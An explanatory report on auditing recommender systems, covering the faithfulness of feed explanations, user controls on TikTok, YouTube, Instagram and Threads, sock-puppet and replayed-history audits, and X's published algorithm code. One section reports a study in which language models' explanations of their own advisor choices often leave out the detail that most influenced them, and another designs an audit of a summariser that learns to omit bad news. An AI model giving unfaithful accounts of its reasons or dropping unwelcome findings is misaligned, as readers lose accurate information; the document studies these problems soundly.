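Some explanations on real platforms can be shown to be false without anyone deleting data. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested TikTok's explanations with an account that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended.

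Other explanations are too vague to test. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) examined Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" notices on advertisements. Most notices on advertisements for particular places didn't mention location, and most on advertisements about a particular interest gave only generic details. The researchers suspect the cause is Advantage+, a set of tools that automates the choice of audience. Their evidence is circumstantial, because Facebook doesn't publish how many advertisers use it.

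Language models can write much more fluent explanations, but fluency doesn't make an explanation more faithful to how the system made its choice. Some systems learn to write explanations from customers' reviews, a practice *FIRE* (2025) criticises because reviews are subjective and often emotional. A diner who praises the cheerful waiters is explaining why she enjoyed her evening, which may have nothing to do with why an algorithm recommended the restaurant. The usual scoring methods don't detect this problem because they give higher scores to explanations that share words with the reviews.

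Asking users whether they like an explanation won't reveal whether it is factual. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that explanations that aren't factual can still persuade people to accept a recommendation.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, tests language models' explanations of their own recommendations. The researchers gave models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 details such as age, income and financial goals. For each client, the model chose one of 13 financial advisors and listed the three details that had most influenced its choice. The researchers then changed one detail at a time to a very different value and counted how often the model chose another advisor.

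| Client detail | Average share of trials in which changing it changed the advisor |
|---|---|
| Listed first | 73% |
| Listed second | 58% |
| Listed third | 48% |
| Most influential unlisted detail | 70% |

In 57.6 per cent of responses, at least one unlisted detail had more influence than the weakest of the three listed. The researchers also ran the opposite test, hiding all but one of the 18 details to see whether that one was enough to preserve the choice. In this test, an unlisted detail beat the weakest listed one in 58.1 per cent of responses. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that figure fell from 76 per cent without reasoning to 40 per cent at the highest reasoning setting.

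These results probably make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are, because each detail's score comes from only three trials and the best of 15 unlisted details will sometimes score highly by luck. But the explanations were unstable. When the researchers repeated an identical request in an earlier check, almost a quarter of the top-three places went to a different detail.

The same explanations described the models' overall behaviour much better than their individual choices. Across all the clients, the details that models listed most often also tended to affect their choices most, with a correlation of 0.90. A bank could reasonably use a large collection of these explanations to learn that age and financial goals strongly affect the model's choices, but it would have less basis for telling one client that her age was the reason for her match.

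Researchers disagree about how to test such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit language models, partly because the models' answers vary from one run to the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and concludes that models' explanations of themselves do help. That is compatible with the results from BNY, because an explanation can improve an observer's guesses and still leave out the strongest cause.

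### Explaining exposure to creators

The gardener who posted the tomato question wants to know why so few people saw it. That requires an account of how the system behaves across all its users, rather than an explanation of why one man saw her post.

Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, tried to explain why recommenders show some films and music to more people than others. They trained three recommenders and measured each item's exposure, meaning the share of users whose top ten recommendations included it. They then trained a simpler model to predict exposure from a few features, such as an item's popularity, its release year, and how often it appeared in the histories of people similar to those who received it. This model accounted for 83 to 93 per cent of the variance in exposure between items.

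Using the music data, the researchers then removed the features one at a time, starting with the least important. The last remaining feature still accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variance. That feature was popularity for two recommenders and, for the third, the share of the recipients' listening made up of songs with similar audiences. The test covered only the music data, though the paper's introduction presents the result as a finding about each algorithm.

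The result for popularity is fairly solid, but the one for similar songs is less so. The researchers calculated that feature only from users who had received the song, and set it to zero for songs that nobody received, so it already contains part of the answer. They reply that other features built the same way contributed almost nothing. That isn't decisive, because a second feature adds little if it only identifies the same unexposed songs as the first.

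Even a correct explanation may not help a musician much. Varasteh and Burke count only release year, energy and the absence of vocals as features a provider can act on, and those features had almost no effect. The musician would mostly learn that her song gets little exposure because it isn't popular, a feedback loop that keeps popular songs popular. The researchers argue that she would still benefit from knowing that low exposure needn't reflect the quality of her work. They haven't yet tested such explanations on musicians or film-makers.

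### Profiles that users can read and edit

A different approach is to have the recommender work from a description that the user can read. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built a system called CCBR that does this in four steps:

1. A model that handles images, video or sound describes each item from its content, such as a photograph of a dress, a film trailer or a clip of a song. It doesn't receive the item's title or the artist's name.
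2. A language model combines the descriptions of everything in a user's history into a written profile.
3. A text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, converts the profile into a vector. Training teaches it to predict tags such as film genres, and then to produce vectors close to those that a conventional recommender gives the same users.
4. A copy of the conventional recommender's scoring component, adjusted to work with the text, uses the vector to rank the items.

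A written profile holds less detail than a full record of someone's behaviour, so a system that relies on one loses some accuracy. Öncel and colleagues compared their text-based system with the seven conventional recommenders they had adapted, using a standard score that is higher when relevant items appear near the top of a list of 100. The last column compares the best text-based version with the best conventional recommender.

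| Data | Accuracy kept, across seven recommenders | Accuracy kept, best against best |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 94–97% | 96% |
| Clothing | 82–97% | 82% |
| Music | 68–91% | 73% |

The researchers conclude that the system "does not significantly deteriorate" performance. That conclusion is reasonable for films but generous for music, where a service would lose about a quarter of its best score.

To test whether the profile controlled the recommendations, the researchers had a language model add or remove one attribute, such as a film genre. Removing a genre strongly reduced the number of films in that genre in the top 20. Adding a genre had less consistent effects. Adding or removing drama changed the recommendations little, probably because half the films in the catalogue carry that label.

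The experiment is better evidence of faithfulness than a well-written explanation, because it changed the profile and the recommendations changed accordingly. But to improve accuracy, the system can also replace the text with a vector learned directly from the user's history. A service that did this while still displaying the profile would show users a description that didn't determine their recommendations.

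When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" in a profile, the system consistently recommended fewer horror films only if its training profiles had included dislikes as well as likes. They could build that version only for films, where users had given low ratings, because the clothing and music data recorded purchases and plays but no rejections. The researchers also used a language model to edit the profiles, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice mistakes in their own profiles or know what to change.

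### What Instagram and Threads let users change

Meta has brought readable profiles to its own apps. Instagram launched Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It extended the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics influencing their recommendations, and can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. A post recommended because of one of these interests may carry a label such as "From Running", which users can press to change their preferences.

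In principle, a user could easily test the label by removing running from her topics and seeing whether the posts stop. But the announcement doesn't explain whether the ranking model uses the summary or whether another model generates it afterwards from the same behaviour, and it gives no figures for how much a request changes the feed. The controls it describes concern topics, so a user can ask for less football but can't reduce the weight given to her own replies.

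Leech's *How to train your algorithm* reports that users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, had been jokingly addressing requests to the algorithm, and that in December 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced a test of a feature that would act on them. The feature, Dear Algo, reached all users in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand in February 2026. Business Standard's *Threads introduces 'Dear Algo' AI feature to personalise feed* (2026) explains that a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. Threads then adjusts her feed for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change, and users can cancel a request early.

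Dear Algo users ask for changes to their Threads feed in a public post, which is awkward if they want to see less about pregnancy or gambling. In June, Meta added Your Algo. Meta's press release on WebWire, *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, describes it as a personal setting that builds on Dear Algo.

Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* predicts that few people will use such tools regularly and argues that their real value is in making users feel in control. It gives no figures, but the argument is a good reason to measure what happens to the feed as well as how users feel about it.

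### Tests of the controls

Earlier controls often did little. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, studied YouTube for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, with the help of 22,722 volunteers. In a randomised experiment, they measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to one that a participant had rejected. Mozilla gives the share of these unwanted recommendations that each control prevented:

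| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

A user who removes a video from their watch history is carrying out the deletion test. One participant removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and YouTube was still recommending similar medical stories three months later. The baking example suggests that other videos in the participant's history may have been enough to keep the recommendations coming.

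YouTube objected to the study, saying in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. Part of the problem may be that users expect "Not interested" to remove a whole subject, when YouTube means it to cover much less.

Kaplan and colleagues found a much stronger effect in their 2026 TikTok experiment. In a first trial with accounts trained on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed "Not interested" every time. The last figure was about the same as for an untrained account. However, TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, and few people would use it as consistently as a program does.

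After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. They call it a relapse if such an account received significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues present the relapses as a weakness in users' control. But if someone starts watching cooking videos again, a feed that responds by showing more of them may be doing what the user wants. The relapses are harder to excuse with sports betting, because someone trying to stop gambling might press "Not interested" so that a later lapse wouldn't bring the videos back. TikTok would need to know whether the user meant "not now" or "never", which a single button doesn't show.

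The two studies don't show that controls improved between 2022 and 2026. They cover different platforms, and Mozilla studied real people while Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts with a single interest. The newer controls on Instagram and Threads need the same kind of experiment, with real users who have many interests and don't correct every post.

### Citations and omissions

A reader can't press "Not interested" or "Show me more" on a sentence that a summary has left out. Citations don't explain the omission either, because they show only where the included sentences came from. For example, a summary may correctly cite a drug trial for a fall in patients' blood pressure without mentioning that more of them fainted.

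To explain an omission, the tool has to keep a list of what it could have included and a record of where each item dropped out, because different reasons call for different corrections. An event may never have reached the tool, it may have ranked too low, or the tool's design may have excluded it. For example, the Briefing Assistant covers only nine categories, and no amount of editing would teach it to include an event outside them.

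When an item ranks too low to be included, the tool can give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have included it. Suppose a weekly report has room for five events, and a supplier's complaint comes sixth with a score of 0.41, just behind a staff change with 0.44. If the manager hadn't deleted a similar complaint last month, this one would have scored 0.47 and made the report. "There wasn't room" and "you deleted one like it" are both true, because the complaint would have appeared if the report had room for six events or if she had kept the earlier one. The second reason is more useful to her, since she may have deleted the earlier complaint only because she had dealt with it.

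A language model that writes freely has no ranked list to check, so finding out why it omitted something requires experiments. The tool could write the summary 20 times with the reader's profile and 20 times without it. If the fainting appeared in 3 of the first set and 16 of the second, the profile would be a likely cause of the omission. A single pair of summaries wouldn't be enough, because the model might include a finding in one run and omit it in the next for reasons unrelated to the reader.

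The tool would also have to select which omissions to explain. If a week has 40 events and the report includes five, explanations for the other 35 would take longer to read than the log. It could give counts instead, such as "nine supplier complaints, none included", with a link to the full list. The manager could then notice a missing subject, but she wouldn't know from the count that one of the nine complaints was about a fire.

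## What can outsiders find out by testing?

The manager who reads "nine supplier complaints, none included" has to trust that her tool counted correctly. An outsider can instead check such a system by giving it known behaviour and recording what it returns, but the right comparison is hard to find.

A feed on its own is weak evidence about the algorithm behind it. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. Her feed is narrow, but her own choices may be the reason. To judge the algorithm, a researcher needs to know what it would have shown her if she, or other people, had behaved differently.

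### Five ways to collect evidence

| Method | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: a program copies public pages | What a platform carries and how popular it is | No record of who saw what |
| Donated data: users hand over their own records | What real people did over months, including on their phones | Volunteers may be unusual, and researchers can't vary what they did |
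| Browser extension: software records a volunteer's screen | What a site showed people, including items they ignored | Volunteers may be unusual, and it misses phone apps |
| Sock puppets: a program runs invented accounts | How a feed responds to one change in behaviour | The accounts may behave like nobody real |
| Replayed histories: a program repeats a real user's actions, then changes course | How that user's feed would respond to different choices | Researchers need real histories, which may be out of date |

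Scraping is most useful alongside another method. If a test account gets few videos about vaccines, for example, a researcher needs to know whether the platform had many to recommend, and scraping can help show that.

Donated data became easier to collect in 2018, when the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect and most online services began letting users download their records. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), Clément Henin, who studies how to explain algorithms, prefers such downloads to browser extensions. He says only keen enthusiasts of auditing will install an extension. Paying participants, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, attracts more people, but some won't let a researcher record their feed for any reasonable sum. Extensions also miss most use of an app like TikTok, which gets about two-thirds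 of its traffic from mobile devices.

Sock puppets avoid the problem of volunteers, but they behave less like ordinary users. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used accounts set up to show interest only in gaming, only in food, or in both. Each watched about 500 videos a day, which would take more than four hours at half a minute per video. Such accounts can show that TikTok responds to an interest, but not how strongly it would respond to someone who watches less and has more varied interests.

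### Testing TikTok with artificial accounts

TikTok's recommendations are partly random, so two accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. Kaplan and colleagues needed to check that the feeds of their copied accounts differed no more than this randomness would cause. To copy an account, they recorded the data its phone app sent to TikTok, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and resent it. This gave the new account a viewing history without playing any videos. They then requested the next 200 recommendations for one account trained on cooking videos, four copies of it and three untrained accounts, without reporting any viewing to TikTok. The copies got about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than the untrained accounts.

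Their statistics are less convincing than their method. They compared two accounts that skipped cooking videos with two that pressed "Not interested", and treated the 400 videos on each side as independent. They aren't, because one cooking video that appears by chance can lead to several more in the same account's feed. The relapse results are weaker still, because each compares only one account that started watching again with one that didn't. The large average effect of the "Not interested" button is probably real, but some of the individual relapses may be chance.

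Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tried to make their accounts more lifelike. They ran 68 accounts through TikTok's website, set their locations to the United States, and assigned most of them one side of a dispute about the flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Each account searched for suitable videos and watched 25 of them, then spent up to an hour a day on its For You feed. The language model GPT-4.1 read each video's description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's topic and side, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account moved on after a second or two. On 350 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95 per cent of the time and the side at least 90 per cent.

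In September 2025, 32 of the accounts started with an interest in cooking as well as their disputed topic. Cooking took over their feeds, and only the politics accounts still got a few videos on their topic. Another 32 started with the disputed topic alone but watched cooking videos if any appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts assigned to each topic received these totals:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
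|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok steers people away from topics that attract misinformation. They argue that popularity can't fully explain the pattern, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have each been used around 20 to 30 million times. That is a reasonable check, but a hashtag's total doesn't show how many recent, suitable videos were available to recommend that fortnight. The accounts also liked and bookmarked every cooking video they were shown, which strengthened a competing interest. The experiment shows that TikTok favoured cooking over vaccination when an account engaged with both, but it can't show how much vaccination content an account would get if it engaged with nothing else.

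The left- and right-leaning politics accounts mostly received videos from their own side. In January 2026 the researchers added four accounts that watched both sides equally. On a scale from 1 (all videos right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. The paper reports a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) with 21 zeros after the decimal point. Four accounts can't provide that much certainty, so the researchers must have counted repeated observations of the same accounts as if they were independent.

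Earlier audits around the 2024 US election found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues think political events at the time of their test may explain some of the difference between those results and their own. TikTok may also have changed its algorithm, and an outsider would struggle to tell which caused the difference.

### Results that expire

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, show how quickly audit findings can go out of date. Trying to repeat audits from several years earlier took them about nine person-months, because TikTok's website had changed and some of the original methods no longer worked. One earlier study had found that following an account affected recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. Some ways of measuring personalisation also gave completely different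 findings from others.

The team then used the GDPR to request TikTok's records of the artificial accounts it had created. The records suggested that TikTok hadn't taken some of the likes and follows into account. The website's follow button didn't seem to work even for ordinary users, so an audit might have found little effect from following because the button was broken.

The simplest protection is to check that the training worked before measuring anything else. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 accounts with assigned political leanings. Before studying the comments, the researchers checked about 60 recommendations per account to see whether TikTok had detected the leaning. They retrained accounts that failed this check and dropped those that failed again. This limits the results to accounts whose politics TikTok could detect.

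### Separating YouTube's part from the viewer's

If a man with far-right tastes gets far-right videos on YouTube, an ordinary audit can't show whether he would have watched fewer without the recommendations. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) replayed real viewing histories in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.

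The main experiment used 125 stretches of viewing, each 120 videos long. Thirty-two came from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right material, a group that made up about 1 per cent of the histories. For each stretch, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the remaining 60, as the real person had. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

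The researchers gave every video a score for the politics of its channel, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. Their estimate of the viewer's own part is a subtraction:

viewer's part = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following account watched

If the person's next 60 videos averaged 0.15 and the rule-following account's averaged 0.06, the viewer's part would be 0.09. A negative number would mean YouTube's recommendations were more partisan than the person's own choices.

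The accounts that followed recommendations generally ended up with less partisan viewing than the real people. This gap was small for centrists. For the others, it was 0.002 to 0.003 larger for each far-right video among the first 60 watched, so people who had watched 20 more of these videos had a gap wider by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

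This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube pulls passive viewers towards extremes, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, but the experiment supports this less well because real people don't choose at random. If three of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right, an account picking at random will choose one of them a tenth of the time, while a committed viewer may choose one every time. The recommender would look moderate in the experiment even though it kept supplying that viewer with the far-right videos he wanted.

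The subtraction also counts choices that YouTube may have influenced as the viewer's own. His real history included videos found through recommendations, and months of those may have shaped his tastes. The experiment begins after any such change and compresses months of viewing into two or three days, so it can't detect a slow shift in preferences.

The team also tested how quickly YouTube responds to a change in viewing. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to change but had no effect on the sidebar. An auditor who checked only one of the two would therefore miss how the other responds.

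*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a similar comparison on Twitter, a 2024 audit in which some artificial accounts used the "Who to Follow" recommender to help choose whom to follow and others ignored it. The accounts that ignored it built more uniform networks. As on YouTube, the recommender no longer looked bad once researchers compared it with what happened without it.

### Reachability and stability

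These audits measure what a feed contains. Other researchers have tried to measure how much control a user has over it. An item is reachable if the user can get the system to recommend it by changing her own behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues imagine a job seeker who wants to move into a new industry. She changes her searches and her profile several times, but the site never recommends the jobs she wants, although it lists them and she is qualified. Those jobs are unreachable for her. In symbols,

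reachability = the highest probability of being recommended the item, over all the changes she is allowed to make

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several rounds of recommendations and distinguishes past from future reachability. Suppose a woman's feed contains only cat videos. Past reachability measures how her recommendations would differ now if she had rated the same videos differently. If low ratings would have brought her more variety, the narrow feed reflects her own choices. Future reachability measures how her recommendations could change if she responds differently from now on. If she starts watching dog videos and still gets only cats, she has little control over her feed.

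A user's recommendations are stable if other users have little influence over them. The researchers measure instability as the largest change another user could cause in her recommendations by altering his own ratings. Some influence of this kind is unavoidable in collaborative filtering, but a system is easy to manipulate if one stranger can transform her feed.

Sharma and colleagues calculated both measures using a million film ratings. Matrix factorisation, the method behind the baking example, gave users more reach but less stability than a neural network that processes ratings in order. For most pairs of users under matrix factorisation, one person could change the other's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely.

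The amount of randomness in a system also matters, and here the figures need care. In the experiments on past behaviour, the chance of recommending an item was proportional to

e^(β × predicted score)

where a larger β makes the system stick more closely to its top choice. Suppose the viewer from the baking example has predicted scores of 0.48 for the restaurant documentary and −0.48 for a wildlife film, and the service picks one of the two. The most she can do by rating things differently is to change these scores to 0.5 and 0.9.

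| | Chance of the wildlife film before | Chance after | Lift (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random, β = 0.8 | 32% | 58% | 1.8 |
| Less random, β = 5 | 0.8% | 88% | 108 |

The less random system gives her a much bigger lift, mainly because she starts with almost no chance of seeing the film. If she never thought to change her ratings, the more random system would serve her better. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern: lifts were mostly just above 1 at β = 0.8, and many were around 1,000 at β = 5. Yet they conclude that more randomness increases reachability, which contradicts their own experiment.

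They offer a way to estimate these measures without seeing inside the system, but the auditor must still change people's ratings and see what the system would then recommend. Outsiders can't do that with real users on TikTok, but they can get a rough idea of future reachability from artificial accounts. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, accounts that watched and liked every flat-earth debunking video they were shown received an average of eight in 15 days, so those videos were barely reachable, although TikTok may not have had many. Stability is harder to test on a live platform, because an auditor would have to feed false behaviour into a system that also serves real people.

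### Finding which part of a system was responsible

Several parts of a recommender can each keep an item out of a feed. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out which part kept an item out.

Their main example is a film recommender with nine search methods. Each method proposes up to 200 films, a merging step keeps the best 200 overall, and a ranking model shows the user the top ten. For one user, seven of the nine methods find *Mary Poppins*, but it finishes 15th. The auditor wants to know whether SimpleX-I2I, one of the two methods that missed the film, helped keep it out of the top ten. Switching that method off changes nothing, so a simple test would suggest that it played no part.

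FunnelAudit then switches off other methods as well. With three particular methods off, *Mary Poppins* is still missing, but it appears in sixth place when SimpleX-I2I is switched off too. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting rival films in the merging step, and the other methods had hidden its effect. The three baking contests in the viewer's history hid one another's effects in the same way.

The measure of responsibility is

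responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + number of other changes needed first)

A method that makes the difference by itself scores 1, and SimpleX-I2I scores a quarter. The program finds the smallest number of other changes by rerunning the merging and ranking for every combination of methods, so nine methods require 512 runs.

Li and colleagues applied this to 258,809 user-item pairs from data on film ratings, beauty products and online retail. Between 93 and nearly 100 per cent of the parts they found responsible had an effect only after other changes. Switching off one part at a time revealed at most 7.45 per cent of the responsible parts.

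These figures partly reflect a broad definition of responsibility. SimpleX-I2I counts as responsible, even though an engineer would be unlikely to switch off four search methods to show this user *Mary Poppins*. The audit also couldn't explain at least 90 per cent of the missing items. They stayed missing whatever the researchers switched off, because the audit could remove search methods but couldn't add candidates or alter the ranking model.

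FunnelAudit requires rerunning a system with parts switched off, which an outsider can't do alone. The researchers tested it on systems they had built themselves. On a real platform, the company would have to run it or give an auditor a way to do so.

### Designing an audit of a summariser

Outsiders can use the same ideas to test whether a summariser that learns from its reader starts to leave out bad news. Chan and colleagues' study of personalised health summaries came close to such a test, but its models didn't learn from feedback, and the researchers didn't count the unwelcome findings that each summary left out.

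Suppose a tool summarises reports of drug trials. An auditor creates two accounts with the same history, then gives the tool different feedback from each. Reader A accepts every summary as it is. Reader B shortens each one by deleting sentences about the background and methods, but never deletes a result that counts against the drug. If B had deleted such results and the tool later left them out, the test would only show that the tool had done as she asked.

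The auditor then gives both accounts ten new reports on the same day, so that an update to the tool can't affect only one account. People who know nothing about the two readers have already marked four adverse findings in each report, 40 in all. They check which of these findings each summary mentions, without knowing whose summary it is.

Say the tool omits 6 of the 40 findings for A and 16 for B. That is 15 per cent against 40, a gap of 25 percentage points. The usual calculation of the uncertainty is

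standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40) = 0.096

95% interval = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.096, or about 6 to 44 points

The interval excludes zero, so the feedback seems to have made a difference. But the formula treats every finding as separate evidence, and findings within one report aren't independent. If the tool skips a report's section on safety, it may omit all four findings at once. B's ten extra omissions could come from just three reports, which would make them more like three pieces of evidence than ten.

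A common correction multiplies the square of the standard error by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of findings per report and ρ measures how strongly they tend to be kept or dropped together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. With four findings per report and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5 and the interval widens to between −5 and 55 points. The audit could no longer rule out that the feedback had no effect.

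This correction is rough because both accounts summarise the same reports. A confusing report may cause omissions in both, and that shared effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. The auditor would do better to calculate the gap for each report separately and treat the ten gaps as the data. Using more reports would be better still, since 40 reports with one adverse finding each would provide much more information than ten with four each.

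More reports wouldn't help if one of the accounts was unusual. Kaplan and colleagues repeated each TikTok experiment with five sets of accounts, and the results varied. The auditor should likewise train several accounts on each reader's feedback. Comparing A's accounts with one another would show how much summaries differ when the feedback is the same. If two of A's accounts differed by 20 points, a gap of 25 between A and B would be weak evidence that their feedback caused the difference.

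The auditor should also count the favourable findings the tool omits, because B asked for shorter summaries, and a shorter summary leaves out more of everything. If the tool omitted 40 per cent of the favourable findings for B and 15 per cent for A, it would have learned to be brief. If it omitted 15 per cent for both, it would have shortened B's summaries by leaving out bad news, which she never asked it to do.

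## What does publishing the code reveal?

Comparing two readers' summaries can show that a briefing tool has started to leave out bad news, but not which part of the program caused the change. The source code might show the cause, but outsiders rarely get to read it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. That audit dealt with news apps rather than a recommender.

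X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The published code has changed so much between releases that any statement about "X's algorithm" needs a date.

### What each release contained

The word "weights" can mean two things here. Signal weights are the numbers in the scoring formula, such as 5 for a reply, which X's staff choose. Model weights are the far larger set of numbers that the ranking model learned in training, and publishing the signal weights doesn't reveal them.

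| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 2023 | Large parts of the recommender's code, and signal weights in a separate repository | The trained models, many of their inputs, and the training data |
| September 2025 | An update that added Grok's labels for posts | The ranking models, Grok's prompts and the live settings, including signal weights |
| January 2026 | A new repository with rewritten code for finding and ranking posts | Any trained model, the signal weights and the training data |
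| May 2026 | A small trained model, a script to run it, and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | The production model, the signal weights and the training data |
| August 2026 | Signal weights, model configuration and the filters that hide posts | The production model, the training data and the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking |

News reports have both overstated and understated these releases. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) described the January release as the complete source code, although anyone using it would have had to train a model before ranking posts. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantial updates to the 2023 code, and X published its new algorithm on 20 January, as it had promised earlier that month. Yet in July 2026, Social Media Today's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* claimed that X had done neither.

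X broke its promise about timing. Musk had said a new release would follow every four weeks, with notes for developers. The next major releases came about 16 weeks later, in May, and 13 weeks after that, in August.

### Tracing a post back through the code

Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 code. They didn't analyse the repository that X started in January 2026, so their counts don't describe the newer system.

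They worked backwards because the code was too long to read from start to finish. First they used X's public statements to list components worth inspecting, such as Grok and the verification badges. Then they traced each decision back from the code that assembles the finished timeline to the code and data behind it. They set aside any code that the For You product never called. They followed the rest until they found the source in the repository or reached something X hadn't published, which they call a dead end. Finally, they put each component into one of four classes.

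| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | Posts must be less than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers it runs with | A discount for unfamiliar authors, set at 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III. Interface only | That the code asks another system for an answer, but not how that system reaches it | Grok's labels for each post |
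| IV. Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

One of their examples is a reply from someone with a blue badge, shown to a viewer who doesn't follow that person. About 35 searches can supply posts from unfamiliar accounts, but settings outside the code determine which ones run (Class II). The code shows the age limit and the check for duplicates (Class I). The author's badge status, Grok's labels and the ranking model's predictions of 15 reactions come from outside services (Class III). By default, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the author is unfamiliar and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, which would leave this one with 56 per cent of its score, but X can change both numbers (Class II). The finished timeline may also include a row of videos from a product whose code X hasn't released (Class IV).

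Even a fully inspectable component may explain little about a feed. X gives accounts a reputation score based on PageRank, a measure that rates an account by who follows it and how highly rated those followers are:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

An account with ten times the PageRank of another therefore gets about 12 more points, unless it reaches the limit or loses points for following too many people. But the 2025 timeline uses the score only as an input to the unpublished ranking model, so an outsider can't tell how much, if at all, those 12 points help a post.

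### Dead ends and abandoned code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the For You product uses. Six are in Class III, including both ranking models and the system that produces Grok's labels. Four are in Class IV, including the definitions of those labels. The other three are settings or data in Class II, including the live values of 30 signal weights. The published code sets all 30 weights to zero, which would give every post a score of zero if X used those values.

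They also found 36 references to settings that the repository doesn't define. All 36 references were in parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 product no longer used, and the July 2023 version defined every setting. The settings included 17 old signal weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check for unused code could have accused X of hiding filters that it had stopped using.

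That check has a limit too. It follows the connections in the published code, which may differ from those on X's servers.

Despite the gaps, the audit found details that would be hard to learn from looking at feeds. If an author had a blue badge, the March 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers were gone by September 2025, but the ranking model still received the author's badge status. The badge could still have affected a post's rank, although the code doesn't show how much or in which direction.

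The 2025 code can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. X's engineers say in a comment that the label is for measurement only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that used it. But the system can record how many posts of each kind it showed a particular user. This is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the counts.

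### What changed in August 2026

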